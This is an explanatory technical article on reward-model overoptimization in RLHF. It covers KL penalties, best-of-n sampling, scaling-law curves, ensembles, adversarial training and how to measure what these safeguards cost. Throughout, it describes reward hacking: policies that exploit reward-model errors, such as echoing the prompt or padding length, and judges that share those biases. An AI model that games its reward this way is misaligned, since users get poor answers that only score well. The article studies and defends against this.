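# What conservative and adversarially hardened reward models cost in RLHF

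## How a policy comes to exploit its reward model, and what can limit it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. It suits tasks such as summarisation, where most people can tell which of two answers they prefer but few could define a good one precisely. Since people cannot judge every answer during training, developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict what people would prefer, and then train the language model to earn high scores from it. The reward model is sometimes wrong, and enough training against it steers the language model towards answers that the reward model overrates. Several safeguards limit this, but they can also hold back good answers, make the reward model less accurate or increase computing costs.

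The usual pipeline, as Lambert describes it in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), has three steps. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on example answers so that it follows instructions. They then collect comparisons between answers and train the reward model on them. Finally, they optimize the language model against the reward model's score. In this last step, the language model is called the policy, the reinforcement-learning term for whatever chooses an action. Here, the action is a whole response to a prompt. The reference policy is the model that this step starts from.

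### From comparisons to a score

The training data for a reward model is a set of prompts, each with two or more responses and a person's judgment of which is better. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, labelers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, which gives six to 36 pairs per prompt.

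The reward model is usually a language model with its output changed. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, took a model already fine-tuned to write summaries and added a layer that returns a single number, the score r, for a prompt and a response together. To connect scores with verdicts, developers assume the Bradley-Terry model of preference. In that model every response has a hidden strength, and the chance that a judge prefers response A to response B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two. With strength written as exp(r), this becomes

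P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The training loss for one comparison is −log P, where P is the probability that the reward model assigns to the person's verdict.

Suppose the reward model scores A at 1.5 and B at 0.5. The difference is 1, so the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%. If the labeler preferred A, the loss is −log 0.73, about 0.31, and training widens the gap a little. If the labeler preferred B, the predicted chance of that choice was only 27%, so the loss is about 1.31, and training narrows the gap and eventually reverses the order of the scores. The strength of the push is one minus the predicted chance of the labeler's choice, so it is 0.73 if the labeler preferred B and only 0.27 if the labeler preferred A.

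The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change it. A score of zero therefore has no meaning until developers choose a reference point, as Stiennon and colleagues did by shifting the scores so that the human-written summaries averaged zero. The loss also constrains scores only through the responses in the dataset, so the score for a response unlike any of those is an extrapolation. Developers commonly check a reward model by its preference accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which it ranks the preferred response higher. When those comparisons come from the same pool as the training comparisons, high preference accuracy is weak evidence about the model's scores for responses unlike those in the pool.

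### Optimizing the score

In reinforcement learning, the policy writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm (commonly proximal policy optimization, or PPO) adjusts the policy's parameters to make responses that score better than expected more likely. The cycle repeats with new prompts. Nothing in this process keeps the policy's responses similar to the text the reward model was trained on, so developers usually subtract a penalty for drift from the score.

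The measure of drift is the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) from the reference policy. With π for the policy, π_ref for the reference policy, x for the prompt and y for a response, it is

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = the average, over responses y drawn from π, of log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

The divergence is measured in nats when it is computed with natural logarithms. It is zero when both policies give every response the same probability. A response that the policy writes ten times as often as the reference policy contributes log 10, about 2.3 nats, to the average. Because the average is taken over the policy's own responses, the divergence becomes large when the policy often writes text that the reference policy would hardly ever write. Developers estimate it from samples by subtracting the reference policy's log-probability from the policy's log-probability for text that the policy produces.

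The objective of training is then to find the policy that maximizes

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where E stands for the average over prompts and over the policy's responses, and the coefficient β sets the price of a nat of drift in units of reward. The same β therefore acts differently on two reward models whose scores have different spreads. Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the charge: it deters the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output, and it keeps the outputs from straying too far from those in the reward model's training data.

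This objective has an exact solution, which Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, take as their starting point:

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β )

The optimal policy multiplies the reference policy's probability for each response by a factor that grows exponentially with the score divided by β. If two responses are equally likely under the reference policy and their scores differ by one point, the optimal policy favours the higher-scored one by 2.7 to 1 at β = 1 and by about 22,000 to 1 at β = 0.1. Actual training only approximates this solution, but it pushes the policy towards it.

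Developers can also optimize without any training. In best-of-n sampling they draw n responses from the reference policy and keep the one with the highest score. The model's parameters stay as they were, yet the selected responses follow a different distribution, and that distribution has a KL divergence of its own. The literature commonly gives it as

log n − (n−1)/n

The formula follows from ranking all possible responses by score, with u as a response's place in the ranking, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. One draw from the reference policy is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n draws has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, so the divergence is the average of log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) under that density. The average of log u is −1/n, so the divergence is log n − (n−1)/n. This is 1.8 nats for n = 16 and 5.9 nats for n = 1,000.

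Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula is only an upper bound on the true divergence. The derivation treats the ranking as continuous, which assumes that the same response almost never turns up twice among the n draws. That is close to true for long free-form text, but badly wrong when there are few possible answers. With two equally likely answers, one scored above the other, the true divergence cannot exceed log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n rises.

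### Why a search for high scores finds the errors

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, report that one leading reward model can give high scores to responses that only repeat the prompt. Asked why the sky is blue, a policy trained against such a model could score well by answering only "Why is the sky blue?" A plausible cause is that an echo is fluent and on topic, as good responses tend to be, and that labelers had few or no echoes to reject. An exploit is a response like this one, which the reward model scores highly although it is poor.

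A flaw that almost never appears in ordinary sampling can dominate the output once optimization is strong enough. In an invented example, the reference policy echoes the prompt once in a thousand responses, and the reward model scores the echo three points above all other responses, which score the same. Best-of-n sampling returns the echo whenever it is among the draws, which happens with a probability of 1.6% at n = 16 and 63% at n = 1,000. For reinforcement learning, the exact solution above implies that the optimal policy echoes the prompt about 2% of the time at β = 1 and about 96% of the time at β = 0.3.

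Researchers describe this effect using two rewards. The proxy reward, which is the one being optimized, is the learned reward model's score. The gold reward is the score that an experiment treats as the truth. Ideally it would come from people, but they are too expensive to consult at every stage of training, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model instead. It labelled the comparisons used to train smaller proxy models. Overoptimization occurs when further optimization raises the proxy reward while the gold reward falls, which Gao and colleagues measured in this simulated setting.

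They relate it to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, and they separate several mechanisms behind it. The mildest is noise. If the proxy reward equals the gold reward plus an independent random error, then picking high scores partly means picking lucky errors. When both parts follow a normal distribution, the expected gold reward of a response, counted from the average, is its proxy reward multiplied by

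variance of gold / (variance of gold + variance of error)

When the noise and the gold reward have equal variances, a response that scores four points above average is, on average, only two points better. Noise of this kind makes the proxy reward overstate the gain, but more optimization still raises the gold reward.

For answer quality to fall, the reward model's errors have to grow as the policy changes. Gao and colleagues give the example of answer length. If longer answers were always better in the comparisons, the reward model may learn to score longer answers higher without limit. This rule is harmless for answers of ordinary length, but optimization then pushes the policy to write answers longer than any in the comparisons, where extra words no longer help but still raise the score. Gao and colleagues expect this mechanism to account for most of the fall in quality. It also explains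 why the problem differs from ordinary overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and worse on new examples of the same task. Here, as Lambert points out, the policy gets better at earning the proxy reward even on new prompts.

Better reward models would narrow the gap but not close it. In *Lecture 9* of the course that accompanies the book, Lambert relays a list of error sources from John Schulman, who worked on the overoptimization study: the reward model cannot fit people's preferences perfectly, it overfits the comparisons it has, and the policy then trains too hard against it. Labelers also sometimes choose a response that only appears to be what they wanted. A reward model that matched their choices exactly would reproduce this mistake, and no simulated gold reward can detect it.

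### Four safeguards

Hardening is any change to the reward model, or to how developers use it, that makes it harder to exploit. Most of the published work falls into four kinds.

The KL penalty is the term β · KL in the objective, and Lambert describes it as the most popular such control as of 2026. It penalizes responses that are rare under the starting model, including echoes. The penalty doesn't depend on quality, so an excellent but unusual response with the same score and starting probability as the echo would be treated exactly the same way.

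An ensemble is a set of reward models, typically trained from different random seeds or on different parts of the data. Developers combine the models' scores by taking the average or the minimum. If three members score an echo at 3, 0.5 and −0.5, the average is 1 and the minimum is −0.5, so the first member's mistakenly high score loses most of its effect. An ensemble doesn't protect against a mistake that all its members make.

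An uncertainty penalty lowers a response's score by an amount that grows with the estimated uncertainty, for instance a multiple of the variance among an ensemble's scores. It is a form of pessimism, which means scoring a response below the best estimate when the evidence about it is thin. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* that a standard reward model returns one number with no indication of its reliability, so developers need either an ensemble or a model that outputs a distribution of scores.

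In adversarial training, developers look for exploits in advance and teach the reward model to score them correctly. Bukharin and colleagues train a separate policy to write responses that the target reward model scores highly and a second reward model scores low. They then add these to the comparison data as rejected responses and retrain the target model. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) combines this idea with pessimism by fine-tuning the reward model to give low scores to responses that a policy selects because they score highly.

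### What a safeguard can cost

Lower output quality is the drawback that users would notice. A KL penalty, an ensemble's minimum and an uncertainty penalty all reduce the reward for unfamiliar responses, some of which are better than anything the reference policy usually writes. If the reduction is too large, the policy stays near its starting point and misses improvements that the reward model had scored correctly.

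Hardening can reduce preference accuracy when it changes the reward model's scores. Using the lowest score in an ensemble may misrank an ordinary pair of responses that most members rank correctly, and retraining a reward model on strange, machine-generated failures may make it slightly worse at telling two decent responses apart. A KL penalty does not affect preference accuracy because it leaves the reward model unchanged.

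The extra compute these methods require is easier to measure than their other drawbacks. With a KL penalty, the reference policy must also process every sampled response. Five separate reward models require five training runs, and each response then needs five scores instead of one. Adversarial training adds a reinforcement-learning run to produce exploits, after which the reward model must be trained again. Developers may have to repeat both steps, since a retrained reward model can have new weaknesses.

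## How to measure what a safeguard costs

The output quality lost to a safeguard is the gold reward that a policy reaches in a run without the safeguard minus the gold reward that it reaches in a run with it. A negative result means that the safeguard improved quality. Researchers have to choose a gold reward that they can query thousands of times and an unguarded run to compare with. Either choice can change the size of the result, and even its sign.

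### Measuring against a simulated truth

Much of the literature follows the simulated set-up of Gao and colleagues. Their gold model was the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. They used a policy to generate pairs of responses to the same prompt, and labelled the response that the gold model scored higher as preferred. This produced 100,000 synthetic comparisons, of which they held back 10% for validation. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest, then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or PPO.

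They shifted the scores so that the starting policy averages zero, and scaled the gold scores to unit variance. A gold reward of 1 therefore means one standard deviation better than the starting policy's average response. Researchers usually make the gold model much larger than the proxy. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that this size gap imitates how human preferences are too complex for a finite network to capture in full.

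Gao and colleagues found that two simple curves fit the results. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and R for the gold reward gained, they are

best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are fitted to each curve. Roughly, α describes how fast the gold reward rises at first, and β describes how fast the proxy's errors reduce the gain. The KL coefficient, also written β, is a separate quantity. It was zero in all of these runs except one set, in which raising it had much the same effect as stopping earlier.

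Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n sampling the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β), where the gold reward is α²/(4β). (One caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the peak score, but that is the peak's position.) For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β log d − β, which is zero at d = exp(α/β − 1). At that point α − β log d equals β, so the peak gold reward is βd.

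The curves also show how far optimization can go past the peak before the whole gain is lost. Best-of-n sampling reaches that point at d = α/β, which is twice the peak's distance and four times its KL divergence. Reinforcement learning reaches it at d = exp(α/β), about 2.7 times the peak's distance and 7.4 times its KL divergence.

Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The reinforcement-learning curve is less reliable. Its slope is infinite at d = 0, so it cannot be right near the start of training, where a cautious developer might want to stop.

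A safeguard that changes the reward model changes α and β. Suppose, for illustration, that hardening lowers α by 10% and halves the fitted β for best-of-n sampling. The hardened model does worse at short distances, where α dominates, until the two curves cross at d = 0.2α/β. That is 16% of the KL divergence at which the unguarded model peaks. Before the crossing, the loss never exceeds 2% of the unguarded peak. After it, the hardened model is ahead, and its peak is 62% higher. An experiment that stopped before the crossing would show only the small loss.

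KL divergence is a fair scale only for comparing runs that use the same optimization method. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n sampling for the same gain. When they plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the two methods looked much more alike.

The amount of preference data matters too. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, their proxies of every size did little better than chance. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable gold reward grows roughly as

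√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the policy may spend. Once K is well above log M, further drift gains nothing and risks overoptimization. A safeguard that keeps the policy close to its starting point therefore has less to lose when the proxy has seen little data, and its measured cost may not carry over to a project with far more.

### Which run to compare with

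If a safeguard prevents a collapse late in training, a run with it will look far better than a run without it that continued until it collapsed, but may be no better than that second run stopped at its best point.

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, report numbers for the first of these comparisons. Their safeguard subtracts a reference response's score from the response's score and passes the difference through an S-shaped function that caps the reward at one. They trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with and without this safeguard, using PPO for one pass through the prompts. An AI judge compared each policy's answers on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark with those of the model before reinforcement learning. After correction for answer length, the win rate was 0.1% without the safeguard and 70.8% with it.

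That is a difference of 70 percentage points in final quality, but Fu and colleagues acknowledge that shaping has only a limited effect on the best checkpoint (a saved copy of the policy from partway through training). Its main benefit is that a developer can stop training at a wider range of points and still have a good policy. This is useful because it makes a badly timed stop less harmful.

The unguarded run may also have too weak a KL penalty. In another test in the same paper, raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the proxy reward but improved the win rate. A developer might therefore get some of the improvement that a new safeguard brings to a lightly penalized run by raising the KL coefficient instead.

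A well-tuned KL penalty is a harder baseline to beat, though not always the hardest. In *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025), PPO without a safeguard got worse late in training. Adding a KL penalty prevented this but gained less than the paper's own method. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and GPT-4 as judge, stopping a run with a standard reward model when a detector flagged exploits gave a higher win rate than training with a KL penalty. A safeguard that narrowly beats the penalized run might still do worse than stopping a standard run at the right time.

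It helps to distinguish final quality, peak quality and quality at equal KL. Final quality is the gold reward after a fixed amount of training. It matters to a developer who sets the length of the run in advance and doesn't check quality along the way. Peak quality is the highest gold reward at any checkpoint. It is a stricter test of a safeguard, but it assumes that the unguarded run can be stopped at its best checkpoint, which a developer could identify only by measuring true quality throughout training. Quality at equal KL compares the gold reward of the policies trained with and without the safeguard when both have drifted equally far from the reference policy. It shows whether the safeguard improves the direction of training or only slows it down.

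To compare methods at equal KL, researchers train each one at several KL coefficients and plot reward against KL divergence. The upper edge of the plotted points is the reward-KL frontier. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) did this for PPO and an alternative algorithm and found nearly the same frontier for both, with differences that mostly looked like noise. A comparison of single runs could have favored either algorithm. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) ran a similar sweep and found a consistent advantage for its new method on three datasets. If the plotted reward is the proxy's own score, however, a higher frontier shows only that a method optimizes the proxy more efficiently, which can include finding exploits more efficiently.

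Researchers can draw the frontier from checkpoints along a single run, which takes less compute than training a separate policy for each KL coefficient. But in *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out that a checkpoint may be under-optimized for its KL divergence, so longer training could find a policy with the same drift and a higher reward. They therefore trained roughly to convergence at each coefficient. Comparing one method's checkpoints with another method's converged runs would favour the converged runs for reasons unrelated to any safeguard.

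### A worked example with three responses

A result from 2026 makes it possible to compute the effect of a reward model without training anything. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, start from the exact solution for the optimal policy. With g for the gold reward, r for the score that the policy optimizes, and β once more for the KL coefficient, they prove that

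gain in gold reward = Cov(g, w), where w = exp(r/β) / E[exp(r/β)]

Both the covariance and the average E are taken over responses from the reference policy (the paper's "base model"). The weight w is the factor by which the optimal policy multiplies a response's probability, so the expected gold reward after optimization is E[g·w]. Subtracting the original expected gold reward, E[g], gives the change. Because the weights average one, this change equals E[g·w] − E[g]·E[w], which is the covariance of g and w. Optimization therefore helps to the extent that it makes truly good responses more likely.

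In an invented example, a prompt has three possible responses. The reference policy gives the ordinary one with probability 0.909, the good one with probability 0.09 and the exploit with probability 0.001. Their gold rewards are 0, 2 and −2, so the policy's expected gold reward is about 0.18. The proxy scores them 0, 2 and 6, which matches the gold rewards for the first two but overrates the exploit by 8. A conservative reward model scores them 0, 1 and 0, which removes the exploit's advantage over the ordinary response but also halves the good response's lead.

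With the proxy and a KL coefficient of 1, the ordinary response's weight stays the same, the good response's weight rises by a factor of e², about 7.4, and the exploit's weight rises by a factor of e⁶, about 403. Rescaling the weights to sum to 1 gives probabilities of 46%, 34% and 20%, and an expected gold reward of 0.26. The other results are calculated the same way.

| KL coefficient | Gold reward, proxy | KL divergence, proxy | Gold reward, conservative | KL divergence, conservative |
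|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.10 nats | 0.28 | 0.01 nats |
| 1 | 0.26 | 1.21 nats | 0.42 | 0.07 nats |
| 0.5 | −1.87 | 6.57 nats | 0.84 | 0.39 nats |

At a coefficient of 2, optimization is weak, and hardening lowers gold reward by 0.10. The exploit is so rare that the proxy's error hardly matters, but the conservative model scores the good response too low, and that does matter. At 1, hardening raises gold reward, and at 0.5 it raises it by 2.71, because the policy trained on the proxy gives the exploit 97% of the time.

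The conservative model does worse at a KL coefficient of 2 partly because the developer has not retuned the coefficient for it. Halving the good response's score has the same effect on its weight as doubling the coefficient, so training with the conservative model in effect penalizes drift more heavily. The resulting policy has moved only 0.01 nats, compared with 0.10 for the proxy's. If the developer lowers the coefficient to 1 for the conservative model alone, its policy reaches a gold reward of 0.42 with 0.07 nats of drift, which is more reward and less drift than the proxy's policy has at 2.

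Comparing peaks gives another figure. With the proxy, gold reward peaks at about 0.45, at a coefficient near 1.35 and a KL divergence of 0.36 nats. With the conservative model, it reaches 0.84 at a similar divergence and keeps rising towards 2 as the coefficient falls.

The example is a favorable case for the conservative model, which happens to remove the exploit's advantage and keep the other two responses in the right order. A model so cautious that it scored all three responses at 0 would leave the policy at 0.18, so hardening would lower the result by 0.27 from the proxy's peak. The example also shows that a reward model's average reliability has little to do with the outcome. The proxy misranks only the pairs that contain the exploit, about 0.2% of pairs drawn from the reference policy. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) applies the gold-model method to reward models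 that write out a verdict. It makes the same point about policies trained on a proxy's verdicts, that where the proxy disagrees with the gold model matters as well as how often.

For real prompts, developers can estimate the covariance by sampling from the reference policy and scoring each response with both the gold model and the candidate reward model. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that about 1,000 samples per prompt were usually enough. They suggest using the method to choose between reward models before any training, but warn that the estimate converges slowly when the KL coefficient is small.

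In the three-response example, 1,000 samples have a 37% chance of containing no exploit. If they contain none, the estimated gold reward for the proxy at a coefficient of 0.5 would be around 1.69, when the true value is −1.87. The method takes little compute and is useful for comparing how reward models treat common responses, but it can miss rare exploits under strong optimization, where the safeguard matters most.

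### How close training comes to the limit

The formula describes a policy that solves the optimization problem exactly, which actual training does not do. Monteiro Paes and colleagues set g equal to r and varied the KL coefficient to compute the highest reward that any method could reach at each KL divergence. They then compared four methods with this limit on two tasks. Two of the methods were best-of-n sampling and PPO. The other two were group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each response with others to the same prompt, and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. One task was to answer harmful prompts from the BeaverTails dataset safely, using a 7-billion-parameter model, and the other was to summarize Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset, using a 1-billion-parameter model. The table gives the largest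 gain in reward within the KL range they studied, up to about 9 nats for BeaverTails and 8 for TL;DR.

| Method | BeaverTails | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical limit | 2.764 | 0.387 |
| Best-of-n sampling | 2.722 (98%) | 0.385 (99%) |
| GRPO | 2.117 (77%) | 0.282 (73%) |
| PPO | 2.084 (75%) | 0.214 (55%) |
| DPO | 1.690 (61%) | 0.218 (56%) |

The PPO figure for TL;DR falls to 0.187 without two noisy runs. Best-of-n sampling comes very close to the limit, but at the high end it needs almost 10,000 responses per prompt, which is impractical for a deployed product. The training methods achieve between half and three quarters of the possible reward.

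These gains are in the reward that the methods were optimizing, not a separate gold reward, so the shortfall is not overoptimization. It does make small differences between safeguards harder to interpret. If PPO reaches 75% of the limit, a safeguard that makes PPO more stable could raise the reward without correcting any errors in the reward model. Fu and colleagues found that their reward shaping clearly helped PPO but helped GRPO less, and they take this as evidence that much of the benefit comes from steadier training of PPO's value estimates. Testing with best-of-n sampling avoids most of this problem, although its KL figures do not transfer to reinforcement learning.

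In the sweeps behind the table, the maximum gain across 13 PPO runs on BeaverTails ranged from 0.918 to 2.084, depending on the settings. Poor settings could therefore more than halve the baseline's gain and make nearly any safeguard look good by comparison. A fair test would put as much effort into tuning the baseline as the safeguard.

### How the judge biases the result

The gold reward in these experiments usually comes from another model, which can be wrong. Gao and colleagues show the answers that best-of-n sampling chose for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 samples, the answer was "A sponge", which the gold model scored 0.48. With 30,000, it was a muddled description of a pothole, which the gold model scored 0.55. Nearly anyone would choose the sponge, but the pothole is the better answer by the experiment's definition. This does no harm when the aim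 is to study how a proxy diverges from the gold model, but it is a problem when researchers read the gold reward as a measure of what people would think.

The bias is worst when the judge and the proxy were trained on the same comparisons. Both can then learn the same accidental pattern, such as a slight excess of long answers among the preferred ones. The judge will give high scores to a policy that exploits this pattern, so the unguarded run looks better than it is and the safeguard appears to reduce reward more than it does. In the three-response example, suppose that the judge shares the proxy's mistake and gives the exploit a reward of 2 instead of −2. At a KL coefficient of 0.5, the proxy's policy would then score 1.99 and the conservative model's policy 0.85. Hardening would appear to lower the reward by 1.14, although it actually raises the true reward by 2.71.

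Eisenstein and colleagues found signs of this bias with real preference data. Their main judge was a large T5 reward model trained on the same comparisons as the smaller models it was judging, and it was more accurate than any of them on held-out comparisons. They also prompted a second judge, the language model PaLM 2, which had not seen the comparisons, to pick the better response. For policies trained by reinforcement learning, PaLM 2's judgments showed more exploitation than the T5 model's, with win rates falling as KL divergence rose. They conclude that judges trained on the same preference data can overestimate performance.

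Training the judge and the proxy on separate comparisons is not enough if both come from the same pretrained network. Eisenstein and colleagues tested this by pretraining five T5 models that differed only in their random seed and fine-tuning each several times into reward models. One reward model then chose the best of n responses, and the others scored its choices. Reward models from the same pretraining run as the chooser scored its choices higher than those from other runs did, and the gap persisted in larger models. Eisenstein and colleagues note that an earlier experiment by Bai and colleagues may have understated the problem, because it split the preference data in half between the proxy and the judge but built both on the same pretraining data. Gao and colleagues used the GPT-3 architecture for both their gold model and their proxies, and they list correlation between reward models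 as a reason their results might not transfer.

A prompted language model is a more independent judge, but it is biased too. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested reward models and language-model judges for biases towards features such as length, structure, jargon and vagueness. The models preferred the structured response 89.5% of the time and the wordier one 60.1%, and across all the biases their choice conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations. If a policy learns to add headings and bullet points because the proxy rewards them, this kind of judge may also score them highly.

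Adding more judges does not solve the problem by itself. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that detecting an error shared by all judges requires evidence other than their scores. If every judge overrates long answers by the same amount, their scores are identical to those accurate judges would give if long answers really were that much better.

That evidence has errors of its own. Researchers often measure the judges' mistakes by subtracting the score of one stronger, held-out judge from each panel judge's score. Any noise in the held-out judge then enters every difference, and Afrin and Shihab show that it looks exactly like a mistake shared by the whole panel. Using two held-out judges would fix this if their errors were independent. Each would give its own set of differences, and noise that appears in only one set cancels on average when the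 two sets are compared.

Held-out judges may disagree about which responses are good. Afrin and Shihab used two from different model families, and the rank correlation between their scores was 0.42 on school mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts. On open-ended prompts, a safeguard could therefore lower one judge's scores and raise the other's. A program can check the final answer to a mathematics problem, but even then a guarantee requires many pairs of responses. With 80 pairs, the allowance for sampling error was about 0.61, while the quantity Afrin and Shihab wanted to bound was around 0.02. They estimate that a useful bound would take about 100,000 pairs.

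## Setting the KL penalty or the stopping point

A KL penalty and early stopping both limit how far the policy moves from the reference policy. Early stopping means ending training, or choosing a checkpoint, before the gold reward starts to fall. Each method requires the developer to pick one number, the KL coefficient or the stopping point, usually without access to the gold reward.

### What stopping too early or too late costs

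The table shows Gao and colleagues' best-of-n curve, d(α − βd), for α = 1 and a fitted β of 0.2, where d is again the square root of the KL divergence. It also gives the number of samples needed to reach each distance.

| d | KL divergence | Samples per prompt | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.25 nats | 25 | 1.05 |
| 2.5 (peak) | 6.25 nats | 1,400 | 1.25 |
| 3.5 | 12.25 nats | 570,000 | 1.05 |
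| 4 | 16 nats | 24 million | 0.80 |

The loss in gold reward is the fitted β times the squared distance from the peak, so stopping one unit short loses as much as going one unit too far. But going too far takes much more compute than stopping short. Drawing 25 samples gets 84% of the possible gain with less than 2% of the samples needed to reach the peak, and going well past the peak takes more samples than anyone would draw.

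With reinforcement learning, going too far is easy. If f is the distance travelled as a fraction of the distance to the peak, the reinforcement-learning curve simplifies to

share of the peak gain = f(1 − log f)

In Gao and colleagues' runs without a penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps. On this curve, a run that stops at half the ideal number of steps loses 15% of the gain, and one that continues for twice the ideal number loses 39%. A developer who might be wrong by a factor of two in either direction should therefore err toward stopping early.

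These curves describe one set of experiments, and losses can be larger in the worst case. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that the loss from best-of-n sampling can be at least proportional to √n · ε, up to a ceiling, where ε is the reward model's root-mean-square error. For example, suppose a bad response has probability 1/n and the reward model overrates it by √n · ε. This adds only ε² to the mean squared error, but the response appears among n draws about 63% of the time. To keep this bound the same, a developer who quadruples n needs a reward model with half the error.

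### Finding the stopping point

Developers usually find where answer quality peaks by saving checkpoints and having people or an independent model compare their answers. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a policy with plain PPO against a 7-billion-parameter reward model and used GPT-4o as the judge. The policy beat the starting model in 50.8% of comparisons after 79 steps but in only 46.8% after 158 steps, although the proxy reward rose throughout.

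A proxy-reward threshold taken from one run is an unreliable guide to the next, though it may take fewer resources to apply than the alternatives. In a separate test with a simulated gold reward, Dai and colleagues ran PPO several times without a penalty, noted the proxy reward at which the gold reward began to fall, and chose the most cautious value. They then trained policies to hold the proxy reward at that level. The proxy reward stayed near the threshold, but the gold reward kept changing, so policies with the same proxy reward can evidently differ in quality.

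Validation loss is no better a guide for methods that train directly on comparisons, such as DPO. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, point out that this loss is only loosely related to the quality of the model's responses.

Developers may be able to stop at the same KL divergence when they change the policy. Gao and colleagues found that policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold reward at almost the same KL divergence, although they tested only these two sizes. Developers need to find a new stopping point when they change the reward model, because the study's fitted β fell steadily as the reward model grew, and a lower β moves the peak to a higher KL divergence.

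After stopping, a developer can collect new comparisons of the current policy's responses, retrain the reward model and continue. If this splits the total distance d into k equal rounds, Gao and colleagues' curve predicts an increase in gold reward of βd log k, where β is again the fitted value. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, a single round peaks at a gold reward of 1.36, and splitting the same distance into two rounds would add 0.94. This gain is extrapolated from the curve, not measured in an experiment. The calculation assumes that both coefficients stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, and it leaves out the cost of new labels.

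### Whether a penalty does more than stop training

Gao and colleagues tested several KL penalty coefficients with a policy and a proxy reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. A higher coefficient made the gold reward level off earlier, much as stopping the run early would have. At equal KL divergence from the initial policy, the penalized policies earned more proxy reward than the unpenalized one but no measurable extra gold reward, so the penalty widened the gap between the two rewards.

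Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, and they mostly used default settings for PPO. PPO also limits how far each update can move the policy from its recent version. This limit slowed the drift from the starting policy and seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty did, for reasons they could not explain. The KL penalty might have a larger effect in a different implementation.

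If the result holds, early stopping gives the same quality for less compute, because the reference policy no longer has to process every response. But with the penalty, the trained policy settles at some distance from the reference policy instead of continuing to move away, so the exact stopping point matters less. The penalty is therefore more useful to a developer who can evaluate only the finished model than to one who can evaluate checkpoints frequently.

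### What KL divergence misses

Because KL divergence ignores quality, a KL penalty can charge more for a harmless change than for a harmful one. Suppose that one policy opens every answer with a friendly phrase that the reference policy uses in one answer out of 100, and is otherwise the same. Its KL divergence is log 100, or 4.6 nats. A second policy matches the reference policy in 99% of its answers and gives an exploit in the other 1%. If the reference policy gives that exploit once in a million answers, the divergence is

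0.01 · log(0.01 / 0.000001) + 0.99 · log 0.99 ≈ 0.08 nats

The harmless habit adds more than 50 times as much KL divergence as the harmful exploit, so a KL penalty strong enough to prevent the exploit could also prevent many useful changes in style or content.

The second policy is better under the penalized objective only if the reward model overrates the exploit enough to outweigh the small penalty. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the outcome depends on how quickly very high scores become rare. The paper defines a distribution as heavy-tailed if the probability of a value above t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t.

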